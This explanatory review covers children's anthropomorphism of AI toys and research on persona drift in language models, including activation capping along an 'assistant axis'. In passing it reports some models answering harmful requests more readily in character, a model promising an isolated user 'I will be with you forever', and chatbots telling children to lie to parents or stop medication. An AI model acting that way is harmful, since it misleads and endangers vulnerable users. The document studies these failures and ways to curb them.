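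Younger children can be more enthusiastic. *Flat vs. Expressive Storytelling* describes an experiment with Tega, a furry robot that told stories. When asked whether Tega could help them feel better, children most often gave the highest of five ratings, and one explained that it "would give a big hug". Both studies predate chatbots based on large language models.

None of these answers shows that a child thinks the machine cares. A blanket can comfort a child who knows it doesn't care about her, and children use the word "friend" loosely. *Designing Smarter Conversational Agents for Kids* (Figueiredo, 2025) summarises a study that points the other way, in which children recognised the limits of talking machines with bodies and did not expect caring relationships from them. The same summary notes that children aged 10 to 12 tend to look for companionship in conversational software. A child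 can want company from a machine without believing that it cares, and the surveys do not separate the two.

### Thirty-five studies of children and chatbots

Research on children and language models is recent. In *Anthropomorphism in Children's Interactions with LLM Chatbots*, Jayathilake and Ma (2026) searched for studies published from 2022 to August 2025 and found 35 that met their criteria, only one of them from before 2024. Anthropomorphism means attributing human feelings, thoughts or intentions to something that is not human. Of the 35 studies, 28 used OpenAI's models, and most lasted only one session or a few.

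Jayathilake and Ma start their explanation of why children anthropomorphise chatbots with a 2007 theory by Nicholas Epley and two colleagues. According to the theory, people know human minds best, so they use that knowledge to make sense of unfamiliar things. They do this more when they want to predict what something will do or when they want company. A name and a backstory encourage children to think of a chatbot in human terms, and lonely children have an extra reason to do so.

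Jayathilake and Ma grouped what children did into five themes and compared three age bands: about 2 to 7, 7 to 11, and 12 and over.

| What children did | Studies | Differences by age |
|---|---|---|
| Treated the chatbot as a friend, teacher, teammate or parent figure | 20 | Found at all ages, but only teenagers treated it as a romantic partner |
| Explained its failures in human terms, such as tiredness or fear | 12 | Found at all ages |
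| Were polite to it, felt inferior to it or abused it | 12 | Politeness and feeling inferior at all ages, deliberate abuse only among teenagers |
| Asked it personal questions or confided in it | 10 | Questions at all ages, intimate confidences only from about seven |
| Knew it was a machine but treated it as a social being | 8 | Comparisons with other technology at all ages, recognition of disclaimers only from about seven |

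The age differences are less certain than they look in the table. The reports of romantic attachment and deliberate abuse both come from a single study. Preschool children took part in only about a fifth of the 35 studies, so a behaviour may be missing from the youngest band because few researchers looked for it at that age.

Some older children recognised and could even predict disclaimers such as "As an AI language model", and used them to tell the chatbot apart from a person. Jayathilake and Ma found no such use among the youngest children and concluded that this protection is unavailable to them. But the finding rests on two studies, and neither seems to have included children under about seven, because the reviewers assigned each study to every age band it covered. The studies therefore cannot show that younger children hear a disclaimer and fail to use it. The conclusion may well be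 right, since a five-year-old has little reason to know what a language model is.

When a chatbot went silent, some children said it was hungry, tired, scared or even dead. If Clover, the invented rabbit from earlier, stops rhyming and starts listing sleep tips, a child may likewise explain the slip by the rabbit's mood.

In ten of the studies, the chatbot appeared as something other than a human, such as an emu, a tree or a lagoon, and children still anthropomorphised it. Jayathilake and Ma take this to mean that fluent conversation alone is enough to make children do so. But several of these characters also had cartoon faces, expressive voices or movements timed to their speech, so the studies do not isolate the effect of conversation. They do show that making a toy a rabbit instead of a little girl won't stop a child from treating it as a person.

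The eight studies in the last row suggest that knowing the facts changes less than adults might hope. A child could explain that humans had programmed the chatbot and then ask whether it was happy. Jayathilake and Ma call this "dual consciousness" and describe it as a willing suspension of disbelief. Their account is close to Clark's view but hard to reconcile with Severson's results. The child might be playing, might think that a programmed thing can be happy, or might want to see how the chatbot answers.

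### A red panda, a parent and a brain scan

Children of five and six often can't explain what they think of a chatbot, which is one reason to measure something other than their answers. In *Young children's anthropomorphism of an AI chatbot*, Kim, Chin and colleagues (2025) invited 23 children of that age to tell stories with Fluffo, an animated red panda. OpenAI's GPT-4 generated Fluffo's words, and a researcher read each reply before the computer spoke it. Only two of the children had used an AI chatbot before.

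Each child told a story with Fluffo alone, with a parent alone, and then with both. The sessions lasted up to ten minutes. Afterwards the children answered yes-or-no questions about what Fluffo and their parent could do, which gave scores from 0 to 5.

| Ability | Fluffo | Parent |
|---|---|---|
| Perceiving (such as seeing and hearing) | 4.00 | 4.95 |
| Feeling (such as happiness and sadness) | 3.57 | 4.86 |
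| Imagining (such as pretending and joking) | 3.71 | 4.57 |
| Knowing (such as understanding and learning) | 4.44 | 4.85 |

Fluffo scored slightly below the parents on all four measures. Its highest scores were for knowing and perceiving, for which the children had some evidence. The software turned their speech into text and used it in the story, so a child who said that Fluffo could hear was close to the truth. Its lowest score was for feelings, which are harder to justify attributing to the software.

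During the stories, the children wore a cap that shone near-infrared light through the scalp. The light that comes back depends on the blood's oxygen level, which rises in busy parts of the brain. Kim and colleagues looked mainly at areas towards the front of the brain, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which is often active when people think about what somebody else knows or wants. Eighteen children gave usable recordings.

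On the right side of this area, children who believed more strongly that Fluffo could perceive showed more activity when alone with Fluffo (a correlation of 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect match) and less when a parent joined in (−0.66). Belief and activity were not linked when the child was with only the parent. Kim and colleagues suggest that children who think Fluffo can perceive work harder to guess its intentions, and that a parent does some of this work for them by explaining odd replies.

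That is a reasonable interpretation, but the data allow others. The session with both partners always came last, when Fluffo was no longer new to the children. The analysis also measured activity in each session against the average of all three, so a child who was above average in one session had to be below it in another. The two correlations may therefore reflect a single result. Activity in a brain area also doesn't reveal what a child is thinking, because the same area can be involved in many kinds of thought. All the children were white and most of their parents had degrees, which limits how widely the findings apply.

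The results on fear need even more caution. Children with more activity in this area while alone with Fluffo tended to say at the end that they felt more scared (a correlation of 0.59). Kim and colleagues present this result as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. Few children reported any fear. The average rating was 1.27 on a scale from 1 to 4, against 3.64 for happiness, and the published figures imply that only about four of the 22 children who answered chose anything above the lowest rating. One child's answer could therefore account for much of the correlation. The children also rated their mood only once, after all three sessions, so we can't tell which session scared them. Of the 19 children who named a favourite session, eight chose the one with Fluffo alone, seven the one with both partners and four the one with the parent alone.

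### Whom children believe

A child can doubt that Clover is alive and still believe everything it says about the moon. Psychologists study this kind of belief as selective trust, the tendency of children to discount informants who have been wrong. In the usual experiment, a child watches two people name familiar things. One calls a ball a ball, and the other calls it a shoe. Then each gives a different name to an object the child has never seen, and the researcher asks the child what it is called. By age four, children generally choose the name given by the person who was right about the ball.

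Children extend this habit to machines. *Ask Me Anything* (Vahedian Movahed and Martin, 2025) cites an experiment by Judith Danovitch and colleagues in which young children who needed names for new objects or answers to unfamiliar questions relied on a computer that had previously been accurate. Vahedian Movahed and Martin saw something similar when they let 63 American pupils, some about seven years old and the rest 12 to 14, question a chatbot about dinosaurs, shoes or astronomy. The chatbot ran on an early OpenAI model in spring 2023. The pupils generally trusted it, and some tested it first. One seventh-grade girl asked how big a T. rex was, which she already knew, and took the correct answer as a sign that she could rely on the chatbot.

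Judging a speaker by past accuracy is sensible with people, whose accuracy on a subject is usually fairly steady. It works less well with a language model, which may be right about a famous dinosaur and give false details about an obscure one in the same confident style. A few correct answers to easy questions can therefore lead children to trust it too much. Radesky and colleagues cite research in which some middle school pupils thought ChatGPT was always correct.

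Adults can also misjudge how far a child believes a machine, because a child may notice its mistake without correcting it. During the visit to the laboratory, Robovie complimented each child on having orange shoes, although the shoes were not orange, and 58% of the children did not correct it. When asked why, many said they had wanted to be polite or had found the moment awkward. One explained, "I just sort of met him, don't want to like embarrass him."

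### Learning from a character

The case for giving an educational machine a character rests largely on research into television and puppets. *When Seeing Is Better than Doing* describes an experiment in which 21-month-old toddlers watched a video of a puppet putting cups in order of size and nesting them. Only toddlers who watched a familiar puppet did better with real cups afterwards than toddlers who had seen no video. The proposed reason is that a familiar character takes up less of a child's limited working memory, the capacity to hold things in mind. A new character can also become familiar. In another study that Calvert and colleagues summarise, toddlers played with an unknown puppet for three months and then learned better from watching it on a screen. Those who had nurtured it most during play learned most.

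The responsive Dora was meant to combine a familiar character with real answers, which a hidden researcher picked from a prepared menu. Calvert and colleagues tested 217 children, nearly all aged four to six, between 2015 and 2017. The children helped Dora shop for a birthday party and learned that adding one to a number gives the next number up. For example, three balloons came down a conveyor belt, then one more, and Dora asked what three and one made. If a child was wrong, the items came past again more slowly, and Dora could count along with the child.

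In the first of three studies, children also rated Dora from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether she was their friend and whether they believed her. Children reached the right answer almost six seconds faster for each extra point they gave her. However, the study did not manipulate how close children felt to Dora, and those who felt closer may have differed in other ways, such as how comfortable they were with this sort of game.

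The second study compared Dora with an unseen narrator who responded in the same way. Children answered just as quickly with the narrator. But when an experimenter afterwards gave them similar problems with real stickers and crayons, those who had played with Dora solved about half a problem more on average. In the third study, Dora either responded to the child or moved on regardless, as she would on television. Children who got responses solved about 0.7 more problems with the real objects, apparently because they talked about numbers more during the game. Together, the three studies provide firmer evidence that responding helps than that a close relationship does.

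A later experiment used speech software instead of a hidden operator. In *Contingent interaction with a television character promotes children's science learning and engagement*, Xu, Vigil and colleagues (2022) had a cartoon rabbit called Elinor ask children questions during an episode about honey and respond to their answers. They assigned 77 children aged four to six to this version or the ordinary one. Children who could talk with Elinor understood the science better, spoke more and thought better of the character, though they looked at the screen less. The software predates today's chatbots. People had planned what Elinor would ask, and neither she nor Dora could make up an answer.

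### When the familiar character is wrong

These explanations of why familiar characters teach well apply to false lessons too. If a child spends less effort getting to know Clover and has more left for what it says, she will take in a false statement about the moon as easily as a correct one. If children accept what a character says because they are fond of it, they will also accept its mistakes.

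Research on teachers supports this worry. Kathleen Corriveau and Paul Harris (2009) had a familiar and an unfamiliar teacher give different names for new objects, and children aged three to five tended to believe the one they knew, even without evidence that she was right. The children then saw one of the two teachers misname ordinary things. When the familiar teacher made the mistakes, four-year-olds and especially five-year-olds trusted her less, but three-year-olds' preference for her hardly changed. Preschoolers therefore seem to trust a familiar informant more at first, and the older ones can lower that trust if they notice errors.

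In the studies of Dora, Elinor and the puppets, no beloved character taught children something false, so we can only infer how familiarity affects whether children believe an AI toy's mistakes from how they treat people. Radesky and colleagues argue that children who are attached to a technology are more likely to follow its advice. They mention reports of chatbots that gave instructions on lying to parents or stopping medication. Those reports are alarming, but they document what chatbots recommended, not how many children followed the advice.

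How well older preschoolers can protect themselves from a machine's mistakes depends on the kind of mistake. A five-year-old who counts four carrots will notice if Clover says there are five. She can't check what it tells her about the moon herself, but a parent or a book could correct it. If Clover says it missed her while she was at nursery, she has nothing to check the claim against, and she may reasonably assume that Clover would know.

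## Why language models lose their characters

When a chatbot behaves oddly, the causes lie in how developers train the model and in the text that the software sends it, though some children think the chatbot is hungry or tired. A model can lose its character in two ways. One is to revert to the default assistant. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had a model play the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt for 102 rounds and then asked it about a drug. It replied, "I am programmed to be a safe and helpful AI assistant."

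The opposite failure is over-immersion, in which the model stops acting as the default assistant and may claim to have lived a human life. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from. Normally it answered that the Chinese company Alibaba had developed it. After the researchers altered its internal activity, it said it had been born in São Paulo.

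If Clover reverts, the game breaks, but the child usually hears the truth about Clover being an AI. An over-immersed Clover is more convincing as a character, but what it tells the child about itself is false.

None of the drift studies below involved a child. Some used adults' conversations with AI tools, and in most the "user" was a script or another language model. A five-year-old changes the subject abruptly, and speech recognition garbles part of what she says, so we can't apply the rates of drift in these studies to toys. The mechanisms of drift are more likely to apply, because toys run on the same kinds of model.

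### How researchers measure drift

The simplest test is to ask a model about its persona at the start of a conversation and again later. A question in the middle of a story can change what follows, so researchers usually ask it in a copy of the conversation and then discard the copy. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls this "snapshot-then-probe". Someone still has to judge whether the later answer fits the persona, and every method of judging misses something.

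A computer program can check exactly whether a model follows a few kinds of instruction, but it is much harder to write one that checks whether the model's replies sound like a shy rabbit's. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) told a model always to reply in French and scored its answers with software that recognises languages.

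*SPASM* (2026) compares meanings instead. Its method turns the first answer and a later one into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and then computes

drift = 1 − cos(E(first answer), E(later answer))

Here E is the embedding, and cos is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two embeddings point the same way. A similarity of 0.9 gives a drift of 0.1. The drift score can be wrong in both directions. It rises if Clover describes its burrow in new words without changing any fact, and it may barely move if Clover says that its mummy lives in the burrow and later that she doesn't, because so few words change.

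Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Persona Consistency*, look for contradictions directly. A judge model compares each reply with each trait in the persona and must quote its evidence. A reply scores 1 if it demonstrates the trait, 0.25 if it neither shows nor contradicts it, and 0 if it contradicts it. The check covers only the traits the designer wrote down. If the persona doesn't mention a mother, the model can invent one on Monday and a different one on Tuesday without contradicting any listed trait.

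Most studies use a language model as the judge, because there are too many conversations for people to read. Luz de Araujo and colleagues checked their judge by having one team member also rate 50 replies. The person and the model gave the same score out of five for 64% of the replies and came within one point for 94%. That is accurate enough to detect a large change in an average, but not to determine whether a particular reply was in character. Ding and colleagues had judges from five model families rate the same answers. Their main judge found an average drift of 0.165 on a scale from 0 to 3, but the five judges disagreed on its direction.

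The studies also differ on what counts as a lapse. Luz de Araujo and colleagues instructed their models never to reveal that they were AIs, even if asked directly, so a reply that mentioned being a language model lost points. Ding and colleagues, who studied the default assistant, gave such a reply full marks and counted a stated preference for the programming language Python as drift. A high consistency score is therefore not evidence of honesty, since under the first rule a rabbit character would lose points for telling a worried child that it is a computer program.

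### Fading attention to the prompt

Li and colleagues gave the best-known early explanation of drift. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt. Their 100 prompts assigned characters, languages, answer formats or facts to remember. Across 200 conversations, Meta's Llama 2 70B followed its own prompt significantly less within eight rounds. It also began to follow the other copy's prompt, which it had never received, presumably by picking up the pattern from the other copy's messages.

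Newer models also take on the style of whoever they are talking to, some much more than others. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026), pairs of models debated controversial topics for 20 turns. When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversation settled into a style typical of that model, whatever the topic. When two different models debated, each moved towards the other's style, but not equally. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a strong influence on its partners' style, and GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. The choice of model may well affect how quickly Clover picks up a child's shouting or baby talk, although children don't write like chatbots.

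Li and colleagues traced the prompt's fading influence to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier word counts when the model generates the next one. The attention weights add up to 1, so every new message can reduce the system prompt's share. In a smaller Llama 2 model, that share stayed almost level during each reply but dropped sharply between replies, after the other speaker's message.

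If fading attention causes drift, more attention to the prompt should reduce it. To test this, the researchers used a method they called split-softmax, which replaces the prompt's share of attention, π, with π^k, where k lies between 0 and 1. If the prompt receives 0.1 of the attention and k is 0.5, its share rises to about 0.32, and the shares of all the other words shrink. The model followed its prompt better, but it did worse on a test of general knowledge as the adjustment got stronger.

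The experiment supports the explanation without proving it. Extra attention to the prompt could help even if something else had caused the drift. Llama 2 also dates from 2023. Several later studies found drift that did not build up gradually, although this explanation predicts that it would.

### A hundred rounds in character

Luz de Araujo and colleagues tested much longer conversations on seven newer models: small and large versions of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters, including the boastful hunter Gaston, the computer HAL 9000 and Lestat, for more than 100 rounds. In half of the conversations, the user interviewed the character about topics such as its childhood or favourite book. In the other half, the user asked for ordinary things that real people had asked chatbots for, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan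 for four days in Lyon.

The characters faded in both kinds of conversation, and more so when the user wanted something done. The models turned back into the default assistant rather than becoming erratic. Their answers to a personality questionnaire moved away from the character's traits and towards those of the same model without a persona. The researchers also looked for word patterns that distinguished the model with a persona from the model without one, such as "Gaston" with "fights" for the first and "As an AI" for the second. By the final round they found 41% fewer such patterns than at the start (95% confidence interval 37% to 46%).

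Larger models kept their characters better. In a regression that grouped the models into three sizes, size had an effect of 17.9 points (95% confidence interval 12.9 to 23.0) on how well a model kept answering questions about its character. Even the largest models lost a significant part of their characters.

Conversations with a toy that only tells stories resemble the interviews, but if the toy also explains volcanoes and helps with spelling, they are closer to the ordinary requests. Parents who want an AI toy to help their child learn may therefore be asking for the kind of conversation in which characters fade fastest.

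At first, models in character were more willing than the default assistant to answer harmful requests, but this gap narrowed as the characters faded. A maker who keeps a character vivid for longer may also prolong this risk.

### The assistant axis

Lu and colleagues looked for the default assistant inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. As a model generates text, each of its layers holds a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or part of a word). The researchers wrote five system prompts for each of 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and had the model answer the same 240 questions under each prompt. That made 1,200 answers per role. A judge model removed the answers that did not play the role. Averaging the activations over the rest gave one list of numbers, or vector, for the role. The researchers did the same for the model with no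 role, and then subtracted one average from the other:

axis = (average for the default assistant) − (average over all fully played roles)

The result is a direction that points from role-play in general towards the default assistant. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, showed that the roles differed most along a similar direction, with characters such as bards and ghosts at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other. The characters a model can play therefore seem to differ most in how far they are from the assistant.

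A reply's position on the axis is its projection. If h is the reply's activation vector and v is the axis, scaled to length 1, the projection is

⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + hₙvₙ

Real vectors have thousands of entries, but three are enough for an example. Suppose the default assistant's average is (5, 6, 1) and the average over the roles is (2, 2, 1). The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The assistant's average has a projection of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.8, and the roles' average has a projection of 2.8. If the activations for one of Clover's replies are (2, 1, 4), its projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, far below the assistant's average. The third entry, which might reflect what the reply is about, doesn't affect the projection.

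Lu and colleagues then followed the projection through conversations of up to 15 turns. The models had no assigned persona, and another language model played the user. Requests for help with code or writing kept the models close to the assistant end. They moved away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Four kinds of message had the strongest effect:

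- pressing the model to reflect on its own workings
- demanding to know what its experiences are like
- asking for writing in a particular voice
- disclosing something painful

Children make gentler versions of the same requests when they ask whether Clover gets lonely, ask for a story told by a dragon or confide a worry. No one has tested whether these gentler versions have the same effect.

A reply's position depended mostly on the user's latest message, which accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation, and much less on the previous reply's position. This fits poorly with the idea that a persona simply wears off with time, and suggests that the user's requests can cause the reversion. In one conversation, Qwen played a broker of illegal financial tips. Questions about the broker's background moved it away from the assistant, and requests for explanations moved it back, until it began to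 refuse some harmful requests again. The recipes and travel plans in the 100-round conversations may have had the same effect.

Movement away from the assistant can be dangerous. In a simulated conversation with an increasingly isolated user, Qwen promised "I will be with you forever" and did not encourage the user to see other people. To prevent this, the researchers developed activation capping, which sets a minimum τ for the projection:

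h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

If the projection is already above τ, the formula changes nothing. In the example, with a minimum τ of 7, the projection of Clover's reply is 5 too low, so the formula adds 5v, or (3, 4, 0). This changes the activations to (5, 5, 4), raising the projection to 7 and leaving the third entry at 4.

The best settings capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, and set the minimum close to the assistant's usual position. The researchers tried this on 1,100 prompts that assigned a persona to extract harmful answers. Harmful responses fell by nearly 60%, without an overall loss on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the isolated user, Qwen still offered comfort but suggested contact with other people. They tested medium-sized open models, not the leading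 commercial ones.

### Drift in real working sessions

Ding and colleagues collected 57 long, real conversations, mostly from people writing software with AI coding tools. They gave a model part of a conversation, asked an unrelated question such as which programming language it liked best, and compared the answer with one given after equally long meaningless filler. A model would typically say it had no preference after the filler, but might choose Python and explain why after the real conversation. When they tried one conversation on 23 models, 17 drifted by at least 0.3 points on the scale from 0 to 3.

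This is a mild shift away from the default assistant. The models became more willing to express tastes, but their answers about what they were hardly changed. The drift was already present a tenth of the way through a session and weakened slightly after that. It depended heavily on the model. In an extension covering models available in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 drifted by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

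### When the software stops sending the persona

A persona can also disappear because of an ordinary programming fault. Fraile Navarro (2026), in *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?*, investigated Paul, an AI agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and exchanged messages with its user on the chat service Discord. Between these messages, the software sent the agent automatic check-ups. In February 2026, after a series of check-ups, the agent began to refer to Paul as somebody else and denied that it could message the user.

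The software sent the persona when a session started but left it out whenever the session resumed, although the model still received the whole conversation in which it had been Paul. Fraile Navarro had suspected that the repetitive check-ups made the model lose the persona, but they caused no failures in 46 tests in which the persona stayed in the system prompt.

The fault made a controlled experiment possible. None of 20 sessions failed when every request included the persona, but 37 of 40 failed when only the first request did. A single check-up was enough to cause a failure. When a conversation full of details about Paul came first instead of a check-up, none of 20 sessions lost the persona, even though later requests left it out. Putting the persona back into the prompt restored Paul in every session where Fraile Navarro tried it.

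An agent could seem to recover without regaining its character. After the user objected, 13 of the 37 affected sessions returned to normal conversation. Fraile Navarro tested whether Paul had come back by asking agents who was talking. Of the 18 that seemed to have recovered, only 1 answered as Paul, and the others identified themselves as Claude. All 17 agents whose software had kept sending the persona answered as Paul. These figures come from a scoring scheme that Fraile Navarro refined after the raters disagreed, but the original scheme gave a similar contrast, 0 of 18 against 15 of 17. The 17 agents that kept the persona also named the underlying model, so they stayed in character without hiding that they were AI.

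The experiments covered one model and one software setup. Others independently reported the same fault three months after the incident, and the developers have since made the software send the persona every time. A toy that sleeps between play sessions could have a similar fault. Clover might still rhyme after waking, and the child would discover the change only by asking Clover who it was.

### Characters that held steady

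Language models can play some characters consistently through long interactions. In *ANIMASK*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) stopped 40 stories and scripts partway through and had six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, act out the rest. Each character had a memory that grew as the story went on and a detailed card describing its traits, relationships, private knowledge and goals. At five points the researchers interviewed a copy of the character, and a judge model scored its answers out of 100 by comparing them with the card.

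The average scores for knowledge, relationships and traits were between 87 and 96, and the typical character's scores stayed steady over the story. Without the card, the model could at first infer much of the character from the story so far, but its answers grew less accurate as the story continued. Despite the good averages, between 17% and 34% of the characters, depending on the model, did not meet the researchers' standard for a persona that was still present.

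The studies differed in several ways at once:

| Study | Models | Task | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 | Follow a short instruction while talking to another chatbot | 8 rounds | The models followed the prompt less and less. |
| Luz de Araujo and colleagues | Seven models available in 2025, some of them small | Play a famous character in interviews or while carrying out requests | Over 100 rounds | Characters faded, especially during requests. |
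| Fraile Navarro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Act as a personal agent | 1 to 15 check-ups | The persona held if the software kept sending it and usually failed if not. |
| Zhang and colleagues | Six models available in 2026 | Act in a story, using a detailed character card | Typically 18 rounds | Average persona scores stayed level. |

The task probably explains much of the contrast. In the stories, everything that happened concerned the characters, and nobody made unrelated requests. The models probably matter too, since larger ones kept their characters better in the 100-round test. Length alone cannot explain the contrast, because Llama 2 drifted within eight rounds. Having a persona prompt cannot explain it either, because the models in the 100-round test also had one throughout, although the character cards were far more detailed.

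The measurements also differed. Zhang and colleagues interviewed characters about what they knew and valued, whereas Luz de Araujo and colleagues also rated the style of every reply. A character might pass the interviews even as its voice becomes blander. Nobody has yet changed these factors one at a time, so their relative importance is uncertain.

A character can also describe itself consistently and still act like the model underneath. Zhang and colleagues compared 3,846 decisions with what the model did without the persona. The model's usual choice already suited the character in about three decisions in four, and the persona demonstrably changed fewer than one decision in five. When the model's usual choice conflicted with the character, the model was usually more cautious. One character, Isolde, said in every interview that no moral rule bound her, then backed away from a forceful act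 just as the model did without her persona. Only 7 of the 240 replays ended with a goal achieved, though 39 of the 40 original stories resolved their central conflict. A toy dragon could likewise call itself fierce every day and never do anything fierce, and many parents would prefer that.

### Reminders, training and changing moods

The simplest remedy is to give the model its persona again. At the least, the software should include the persona in every request, which was all that Paul needed. But the system prompt comes at the beginning of the text, far from the latest message in a long conversation. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the prompt just before the user's messages. This worked better than split-softmax late in a conversation and worse near the start. It also takes up some of the limited text that a model can process at once, and it will not help if the prompt contains contradictory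 instructions.

Ding and colleagues inserted a single reminder, an exchange of about 78 tokens, after a coding session, and nearly all the models went back to answering like the default assistant. On formatting tasks, a similar exchange that did not mention the persona worked equally well, so the interruption itself may account for part of the effect.

The reminder's content still matters. This one described the model as having no aesthetic preferences or opinions about the user, so it would not suit Clover, a rabbit who is supposed to like rhymes. A toymaker would need a reminder that restates Clover's persona, and would have to decide whether that persona includes knowing that it is an AI.

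Developers can also train a model to stay in character. Li and colleagues attributed drift ultimately to training models on single exchanges, although people hold long conversations with them. For *PersonaArena*, Shi, Lian and colleagues (2026) built training material from multi-turn scenes. They created 1,000 personas from the posts of real bloggers, replacing names and other private details, and had models act them out with other simulated people. Three judge models scored each performance, and a fourth settled serious disagreements.

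Shi and colleagues then trained models in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good performances. In direct preference optimisation, it gets a better and a worse performance of the same scene, and training makes the better one more likely. They report that their material improves role-playing. But judge models decided which performances were good, so training may partly teach a model to score well with the judges. Qwen3-32B, for example, was a performer, a judge and the model that played the supporting characters.

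Perfect sameness would not make a good character either, since a rabbit that is equally cheerful about a birthday and a lost tooth soon seems mechanical. Qi and colleagues separate what must stay fixed from what may change. Their system has a permanent layer of traits, a middle layer for stress and sense of purpose, which changes slowly, and a top layer for mood, which changes quickly. Mood runs from 0 to 10, and each event raises or lowers it by up to 2:

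new mood = old mood + effect of the event, kept between 0 and 10

If Clover's mood starts at 5, it might fall to 3 when Clover hears that a friend cannot visit, and a song might bring it back to 4. Clover remains a shy rabbit throughout. The system scores each reply for fidelity to the fixed traits and for fit with the current mood, then uses the lower score. A reply that scores 0.2 for traits gets no more than 0.2 overall, even if it suits the mood well. The system rewrites any reply that scores below 0.6.

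Qi and colleagues tested the system on three models and five adult personas, over roughly 100 to 150 turns of scripted successes and setbacks, mainly in Chinese. The average score was 0.92, compared with 0.73 for an ordinary fixed persona. Tracking feelings alone raised the score to 0.89.

The improvement is limited evidence about identity, because the ordinary persona already scored 0.95 for keeping its fixed traits, against 1.00 for the full system. Its score for mood was only 0.57, but its prompt kept the mood at neutral, so it was bound to do badly on a measure that rewards changing moods. The system also protects only the facts that its designers put in the fixed layer. They would have to include Clover's mother from the start, or add her when the model first mentioned her.

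### Why steadying the assistant may weaken the rabbit

Reminders, training and fixed traits can support whatever persona a designer chooses. Activation capping, as Lu and colleagues used it, supports only the default assistant. They defined the axis by subtracting the average of the played roles from the assistant's average, so pushing a model towards the assistant also pushes it away from role-play. In the numerical example, capping moved Clover's reply from 2 to 7, close to the assistant's 7.8, which might remove the rabbit's shyness and rhymes.

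This is an inference, because none of the four tests that Lu and colleagues used to check for side effects measured role-play. In one of their case studies, Qwen with capping still accepted the part of a broker of illegal tips, but it refused the user's requests or suggested ethical alternatives. A capped Clover might likewise keep its name and its burrow but start to sound like a polite adviser. Capping might also stop the model from promising a lonely child that it will be her only friend.

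A maker might avoid the trade-off by measuring the range in which Clover's replies normally fall and keeping them within it. Lu and colleagues note that their formula can set a maximum as well as a minimum, which would limit both reversion and over-immersion. They tested only a minimum, which they set for the assistant.

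## What child-facing characters say about themselves

In most drift studies, a researcher or another program asked the questions from a script. A child has no script, and within a minute she may ask a toy what it likes to eat, whether it can swim and whether it likes her. The toy's favourite food is part of the story, but whether it can swim depends on its wiring, and whether it likes her depends on what, if anything, goes on inside it.

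A character's statements about itself therefore fall into three kinds:

| Kind of statement | Example | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Fact of the story | Clover was born in a burrow and loves radishes. | The designer, the child or the model makes it part of the story. |
| Fact about the device | Clover cannot hear when its power is off. | The toy and its software work that way. |
| Claim about the relationship | Clover missed the child while she was at nursery. | Something in the toy amounts to missing her. |

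A sentence can describe both the fictional character and the physical toy. "I can't go in the bath" suits both a rabbit that hates water and a toy with a battery.

### What children ask

The largest record of children questioning a character about itself comes from a summer workshop Xiao and colleagues ran at five American primary schools. The 76 children, aged seven to nine, each chose a familiar toy. The researchers could identify 71 of the toys, including 33 stuffed animals, 11 vehicles, a tennis ball and a dumpling. The children wrote down each toy's special job, its personality and what it could and could not do. They then entered a version of this description on a website and talked to the character by typing or speaking.

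The children designed their toys more as characters than as machines. In 48 of 71 designs the child gave the toy a warm personality, using words such as "kind" or "happy", and in 41 the child ruled out rudeness, bullying or bad language. Few children mentioned intelligence. Some required their toys to tell the truth.

The conversation logs cover 68 children and contain 1,541 messages in which a child tested the toy in some way:

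| What the child tested | Messages | Children | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and persona | 511 | 61 | "What is your special job?" |
| Knowledge | 496 | 60 | "What is the largest dinosaur?" |
| Capabilities and limits | 331 | 60 | "Can you eat fried worms?" |
| Memory | 141 | 36 | "What's my name?" |
| Feelings and friendship | 62 | 24 | "Do you like me?" |

Many of the identity questions were about details the child had not entered, such as whether a toy had a sister, who its best friend was and what its life was like. The model had to invent an answer and then keep to it. Questions about feelings made up 4% of the tests, but more than a third of the children asked at least one. A few asked whether the toy was married or had a crush.

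Twenty-seven children also told their toy who it was, in a total of 103 messages. One built up the toy's name in stages, from Stitch to Stitch Hawaii McCauley, gave it a sister called Angel, and asked it to repeat its "whole full name", which it did. Another said her name was Isabella and the toy's was Mia. When she asked its name the next day, it answered "Mia, your friendly story helper!" At least 13 children told the toy a fact about itself and then checked within the next 20 turns whether it remembered something.

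Others asked questions that followed from the toy's own answers. A toy shark said it was at work in the Krusty Krab, the burger restaurant from the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants*. Its owner asked for a burger and got a joke about one, then asked where the boss was and whether the shark was off work. These questions show close attention to whether the story made sense, but they aren't evidence that the child thought a shark had a job.

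### When the toy's answers did not match

Xiao and colleagues found 58 episodes, involving 30 children, in which a toy's behaviour clashed with something the child had asked for or the pair had already established. Three concerned capabilities or limits. The other 55 fell into these groups:

| Mismatch | Episodes | Example | How children responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| The toy forgot or contradicted an established fact | 36 | A toy got its own name wrong. | They corrected or reminded it in 34. |
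| The toy misunderstood, ignored or refused a request | 12 | A toy refused to make a child happy. | They repeated the request or insisted in all 12. |
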